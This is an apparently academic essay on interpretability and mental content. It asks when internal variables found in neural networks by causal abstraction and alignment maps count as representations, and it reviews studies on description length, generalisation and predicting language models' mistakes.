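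The model seems to add almost as well without the two directions mapped to the carry variable. It got 99.1 per cent of sums right before the researchers removed them and 98.8 per cent afterwards. Removing two random directions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the model wasn't using those directions, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't need a carry variable.

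The geometry also gave reason to doubt that the network used a carry variable. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a direction at right angles to it moved the answer up or down by ten. In subject-verb agreement, where the variable was genuine, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also steered the output. In the addition task, the researchers could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten. A variable that worked equally well for adding other amounts would be a poor explanation of why carrying adds ten.

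The definition of a parasite feature still relies on judgement. It requires the two directions to be "causally independent" in the model's normal operation, which the researchers admit is hard to define for a neural network. Gender and verb number are an easy case because they are unrelated in English. A carry and an increase of ten are related in arithmetic, so whether their directions are independent has to be judged by what the model does.

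Makelov and colleagues had raised the same difficulty in 2024, arguing that some edits seem to change a variable only because they activate a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an edit that uses one isn't necessarily misleading. This is a fair point, so researchers can't reject an alignment merely because part of it lies along an unused direction. They need to know whether the model itself connects the direction that distinguishes the inputs to the direction that changes the output.

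### Simplicity, new inputs and untrained controls

Researchers could penalise complicated maps instead of banning non-linear ones. The Pythia results give this idea some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained substantially, while the eight-layer map reached it even before the model was trained. We would expect this if training gradually made the variable easier to read.

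Nobody has a principled way to set the penalty for complex maps. If it is too small, an untrained model passes the test, but if it is too large, the test rejects variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who trained probes faced the same choice and never settled it. A penalty would also do little to exclude parasite features, since the maps that find them are only slightly more complex than rotations.

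Testing a map on new inputs can help, depending on what is new. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the original training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When the test sentences used new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one fitted reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model must therefore have depended on names that the map had been trained on.

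In the puzzle about pairs, however, the maps still reached over 80 per cent on untrained networks when tested on new examples. These were random numbers from the same range as the training examples, so a map that had learned to compare numbers could handle them. The parasite features also passed tests on held-out examples. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to compute the algorithm itself or that relies on a correlation present in all inputs of the same kind.

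Untrained networks are a useful control because any success with them must come from the map or from information about the input that survives random processing. If a map does equally well on trained and untrained networks, its accuracy is no evidence about what training produced. However, a trained network could pass and an untrained one fail even though the trained network doesn't use the proposed variable. This can happen because parasite features need directions that separate the inputs cleanly and directions that steer the output, and training tends to produce both. Stitching had the same weakness, since testing an untrained sender did not show that tidy clusters were enough for success.

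A better control is a network that solves the same task by a different known method, such as the networks trained to use one of the two algorithms for three pairs. If the map fits the wrong algorithm as well as the right one, the test doesn't distinguish between them. This control is harder to arrange for a large language model because nobody knows which algorithm the model uses. Researchers can at least test several rival algorithms on the same model with the same kind of map, then remove the variable they found to see whether the model depends on it.

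### Several algorithms for one network

Even with these precautions, more than one mapping may fit. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment between a given network and algorithm isn't unique.

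A network can sometimes implement two different algorithms without any conflict between them. For the puzzle about pairs, one algorithm computes both comparisons before combining them, and another computes only the first comparison and does the rest in a single step. Any network that implements the first algorithm also implements the second, because the second only leaves out a detail.

The algorithms for three pairs conflict, because they predict different results when an experimenter changes a stored value. If a network seems to implement both, either at least one alignment must rely on something other than the network's own way of solving the task, or the network must contain both methods. It is plausible that a network could contain both, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to have two ways to get from "Dallas" to "Austin".

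Finding one algorithm in several places causes a different problem for anyone looking for a representation's vehicle. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign each one its own block of the network. In the rival circuit, for example, the translated B₂ depends on D₁ and D₂ together, but D₁ is already the vehicle for B₁.

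### From algorithm to content

Causal abstraction is a relation between causal models, and its definition doesn't mention representation. So even if an alignment passes all these checks, Krakauer and Ramsey could accept that h₁ and h₂ hold the algorithm's first comparison and still call them a causal mediator rather than a representation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think content can come from the role a variable plays. If x₃ and x₄ already stand for two facial expressions, and the output stands for the answer to the puzzle, then h₃ and h₄ together stand for whether the expressions match. In their view, B₂ in the algorithm also meets Harding's criteria for representation. This account explains the content of intermediate states by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content, so it doesn't explain how content first arises. It does partly meet Ramsey's job description challenge.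 The network compares the two results, and that comparison gives the right answer only because each result records whether a pair matches.

The rival circuit shows why this is more than a correlation. D₁ also perfectly records whether the first pair matches, but the circuit never uses it. On the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three levels, h₁ and h₂ represent the match but D₁ doesn't, even though all three carry the same information.

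Errors are harder to account for, because Fodor's disjunction problem arises again. Suppose a network follows the three-comparison algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair of shapes as a match. We would naturally explain its wrong answers by saying that it misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm with a built-in exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm no internal state is wrong.

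Causal abstraction alone favours the algorithm with the exception, since it matches the network after every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm anyway. A larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and correct them, gradually moving the network towards the simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm might also make better predictions, even though it fits the present network less exactly. A realist who says the network misrepresents the pair needs a reason of this kind, because the interchange tests don't provide one.

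## Whether the representational description is shorter and predicts new behaviour

Simplicity must bring some benefit to justify preferring a simple algorithm over one that fits the network exactly. An observer can measure whether a description with an internal variable is shorter than a list of everything the system does, and whether it predicts what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

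### Counting the bits

Suppose module A receives the name of one of 1,000 towns in the 48 contiguous US states and sends a signal to module B. B also receives the name of one of 1,000 television programmes, and outputs "yes" if that programme is airing in that town at 9 p.m. New York time. The most direct description of what the two modules do together is a table with a row for each town and a column for each programme. At one bit per cell, the table takes 1,000,000 bits.

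Now suppose B responds only to which of four classes the town is in. Naming one of four classes takes 2 bits, so a list of the towns' classes takes 2,000 bits. A second table, with B's answer for each class and programme, takes another 4,000. The new description reproduces every answer with 6,000 bits, less than one per cent of the original table. With k classes, its length is

1,000 × log₂ k + 1,000 × k bits

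If every town needs its own class, k is 1,000. The list of classes takes about 10,000 bits, and the second table is as large as the original, so the extra variable saves nothing. The two descriptions are equally long at about 990 classes. The size of the saving matters, because a variable that saves only a few bits is hardly better than none.

Real networks are seldom this tidy. If B gives an unexpected answer in one per cent of cells, we can list the exceptions, as Dennett did for his noisy bars. Naming one cell in a million takes about 20 bits, so 10,000 exceptions bring the total to about 206,000 bits, which is still only a fifth of the table's size. We could also leave the exceptions out and accept the errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, endorse a maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale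 of precision". They add that the right precision depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing that a system is safe takes more precision than steering it roughly.

The full table is also a weak baseline. If A and B together have 5,000 weights of 16 bits each, the weights reproduce every answer in 80,000 bits. The four-class description is still shorter than that, but by much less than it is shorter than the table.

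A fair count must also include the bits it takes to write down the alignment map, which an observer needs to find the four classes in A's activations. The maps behind the triviality theorem in effect contain a table of the algorithm's outputs, so their length would cancel whatever bits the algorithm saved. Counting the map's bits is one way to penalise complicated maps, although the count depends on how precisely one has to write the map's numbers.

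### From a variable to a content

The description takes 6,000 bits whether we call the classes Eastern, Central, Mountain and Pacific or just 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its shorter length therefore justifies positing a mediating variable but not yet a claim about what the variable stands for, so Krakauer and Ramsey could accept the whole calculation.

A shorter description also doesn't always help people understand a system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation exploits regularities. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. But they point out that a zip file is also shorter than the original and doesn't obviously explain anything.

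Even without a content, the variable lets an engineer predict some answers. If the engineer gives A a new town, its answers for two well-chosen programmes may be enough to identify the town's class, and the engineer can then predict the other 998. If the classes are time zones, the engineer can look the town up in an atlas and predict all 1,000 answers before running the network. This is the best argument for including content in the description, because content connects the signal to facts that are not in the table.

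Testing the description on new towns can also show that it is wrong. Most of Texas is on Central time, but El Paso is on Mountain time. If the original 1,000 towns included no such exceptions, the signal might stand for the town's own time zone or for the main time zone of its state. Both readings fit the table and take the same number of bits, but for El Paso the first predicts the answer "Mountain" and the second predicts "Central".

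*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the choice has practical consequences. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose one neuron controls whether the model writes "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model seems to infer a person's sex from their job. If it stands for "male", the neuron by itself is no evidence of bias. Researchers can only tell which it stands for by testing the model on sentences unlike its training data.

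A sceptic could reply that the engineer can run the network on El Paso and get its exact answers. That works, but it gives one answer at a time and doesn't show whether the answer is right. A harder objection to answer is that "A's signal depends on the town's time zone" makes the same predictions as "A's signal stands for the town's time zone". The second statement adds only that a Central signal would be wrong for El Paso, and this doesn't predict any output.

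### Why generalisation might require content

In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) asks why anyone should attribute content to a network when its weights already determine its response to every input. His answer starts from the fact that many networks correctly classify samples they weren't trained on. The weights don't provide a general explanation of this, because networks trained on the same task usually end up with very different weights.

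Shea looks instead at the hidden layers, those between input and output. Each sample produces a pattern of activation there, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After training, the points for correctly classified samples often form clusters, and Shea takes these clusters to be the vehicles of content. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had an output unit for each speech sound but none for vowels or consonants in general. Its hidden layer nevertheless grouped vowels separately from consonants.

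Clusters have content, on Shea's account, if they meet four conditions:

- The network correctly classifies samples whose input codes differ from those in training.
- The new samples fall into the same clusters as the training samples.
- They do so because they share some property with those training samples.
- That property is relevant to the network's task.

A purely internal description can meet the second condition by recording that the network treats new and old samples alike. But it doesn't explain why treating them alike keeps giving the right answer. Shea argues that to explain this, we have to mention what the samples have in common. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) used his account of vehicles to argue that such networks have representations.

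His example of failure comes from unpublished work in which researchers trained a network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the original photographs but failed badly on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. On those photographs, "tank" and "morning light" described its internal states equally well.

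Shea is right that an explanation of *correct* answers has to mention the samples, since whether an answer is correct depends on them. The sceptic can still say that the clusters merely depend on a property of the samples. Shea's further reason for speaking of content is that the network can misrepresent a sample. When a new sample without the property falls into a cluster, the hidden layer misrepresents it, and so the output is usually wrong. A content claim is therefore strongest when it predicts particular mistakes. For example, if A puts El Paso in the Central class, B should be wrong about exactly those programmes that are on the air in one zone and not the other.

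### More than a minimal implementation

Geiger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causal abstraction. They don't think their minimal notion of implementation is enough to explain what a system will do in untested cases. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how it will respond to further training, and often can't say exactly what a task includes.

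Suppose a child correctly judges whether a pair of shapes is like a pair of faces, and we explain this by the algorithm that makes three comparisons. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same comparison should apply to them. If the child fails, the internal state we took to stand for "same" stands at best for "same" for a narrower range of objects.

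Such a prediction works only if the network assigns new inputs to the variables in the right way. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the proposed vehicles are foreign to how the network works. In the rival circuit, for instance, the second comparison appears only under a translation, so there is no particular reason to expect arrows to produce the right value.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest why shorter descriptions might predict new behaviour better. Researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and evidence suggests that people and neural networks tend to learn solutions that compress their data. If so, a short description is more likely to match what the network learned. This is plausible as a general tendency, but a solution that seems short to a researcher may not be the one a particular network learns in training.

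### Predicting a language model's mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether internal variables help predict when a language model will be right. In the paper's five tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct had to judge whether an item's price lies between two amounts, work out which person a sentence refers to, recall facts, answer multiple-choice questions and follow an instruction.

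For each task, Huang and colleagues took an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and used distributed alignment search to find its variables in the model. In the price task, the variables record whether the price is below the upper limit and whether it is above the lower one. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the task, such as the currency or the language of the names, and the model made more mistakes.

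Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable from a new question into old ones. Suppose the new question is whether an item costing 5 lira is priced between 2 and 8 lira, and the model says "yes". An old question asked whether an item costing 9 dollars was priced between 4 and 7 dollars. The model answered it correctly, and the answer was "no" because the price was over the upper limit. The researchers copy the variable for "below the upper limit" from the new question into the old one. If the model computed that variable in the usual way, the old answer should change to "yes". They repeat this with other old questions, and the more often the algorithm's prediction holds, the more likely they judge the new answer to be right.

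Huang and colleagues compared the method with two common alternatives. The first measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The second is a linear probe that learns to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the last word of the question. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column gives the best score from several versions of the confidence measure.

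| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after (%) | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96, 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 98, 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 90, 78 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65, 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
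| Instruction, greater length | 97, 96 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less clear on familiar questions. For prices, for example, it scored 0.907 before the change of currency, while the probe scored 0.955. Many internal features predict success on familiar questions, but few still do when the questions change, and those few are largely the ones the model uses.

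The method needs a good algorithm to start from. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to abstract algebra, the researchers knew little beyond the questions' shared format, and on familiar questions confidence did slightly better than the method. The price result also required a rule for extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's output. A version that compared only the first few words scored 0.624, no better than confidence. Some variables in early layers passed swap tests almost perfectly but predicted success poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

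These results are good evidence that a mediating variable can carry over to new inputs. They are weaker evidence about what the variable represents, because the method can take its expected value from the model's own answer. Suppose the model incorrectly classifies a price of 9 lira as below a limit of 8, stores that result cleanly and answers "yes". The variable would have its usual effect, and the method would wrongly predict a correct answer. Detecting this mistake requires comparing the stored value with the actual price, which means treating the variable as a record of the price.

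### Patterns that predict without helping

Huang and colleagues think that only features a model uses can reliably predict what it will do. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found an apparent exception. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, every accepted string was properly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and every rejected string had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking how they nest. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

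All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. The team then examined each network's attention at the end of those strings. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the places where the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones, which never happens in a nested string. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

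Li and colleagues tested whether the head represents violations of nesting and whether the network uses this information to reject strings. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks whose heads consistently attended to violations, nesting accuracy on the new strings fell, as expected. But most of the networks had another type of head, which attended to violations in some strings and to the other brackets in the rest. When these heads were active on the new strings, flattening the attention improved accuracy, so the pattern that predicted the nesting rule had made the network worse at following it.

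Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on new strings. They take an explicitly instrumentalist approach, judging a description by its predictions without requiring it to describe the real mechanism. This approach is reasonable for predicting when a network will fail. But successful prediction doesn't support the claim that one module uses a representation sent by another, and testing that claim still requires an intervention.

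Intervening on the same networks can also mislead a researcher who tests only familiar inputs. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6 per cent on average, and a network's drop in accuracy on those strings was only weakly related to its drop on new ones. Networks may have backup mechanisms that work only for familiar inputs, so if removing a state has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network never uses it.

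Some of the one-layer networks that Li and colleagues studied followed neither rule on new strings, and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers, so the shortest description of their familiar behaviour would not have predicted it. Penalising large weights during training, a common way to discourage memorisation, pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting but those with two layers towards nesting. Which rule is simpler for a network evidently depends on how many layers it has.

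### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. They propose a further standard, *explanatory faithfulness*, which an explanation meets, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. The explanation "The network detects violations and therefore rejects the string" may predict the right outputs, but it isn't explanatorily faithful if the supposed detector contributes nothing to the rejection.

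This distinction is useful but relies on a realist assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, made up of computations over its learned representations, and that researchers try to extract this explanation. Egan could accept that the network performs these computations and still treat the contents of the representations as a gloss.

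The standard also has to require a simple translation between the explanation and the activations because, as with alignment maps, one that is too flexible would let almost anything match. A good explanation must be short as well as faithful, since a complete copy of the network matches it perfectly but explains nothing. The definition covers only a stated range of inputs, so it gives no assurance about inputs outside that range.

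Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require mechanistic explanations to be falsifiable. Lee and colleagues define a falsifiable explanation as one that targeted tests or interventions could disprove, and think many current claims about features don't meet this standard. Editing a feature often changes several behaviours, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Sometimes several different features seem to control the same behaviour, and nobody can say which is the real cause. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations, but which did not generalise to ordinary web text.

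Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's three criteria but loosen the third, which concerns misrepresentation. They require only that inserting information about a property makes the model more likely to treat an input as having that property. The edits to the Othello board meet this looser criterion, but Harding's original gives better evidence of content.

### A checklist

To be falsifiable, a claim that one module sends another a representation should state in advance which results would count against it. A researcher can use these tests:

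| Test | Result that would count against the representational description |
|---|---|
| Remove the information, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. | The output changes no more than after a random edit of the same size, and no other copy explains why. |
| Replace the state with one from another input. | The output gets worse but doesn't change in the way the proposed content predicts. |
| Pass the signal to a module that didn't train with the sender, using a simple translation. | A signal from an unrelated input helps just as much. |
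| Fit the same kind of alignment map to an untrained network and to rival algorithms. | The map fits these equally well. |
| Count the bits in the description, including the translation and the exceptions. | It is no shorter than the best description without the variable. |
| Find unfamiliar inputs on which rival contents disagree, and predict the outputs. | A rival content, or a description with no content, predicts them at least as well. |
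| Find a natural error in the state and correct it. | The output doesn't improve. |
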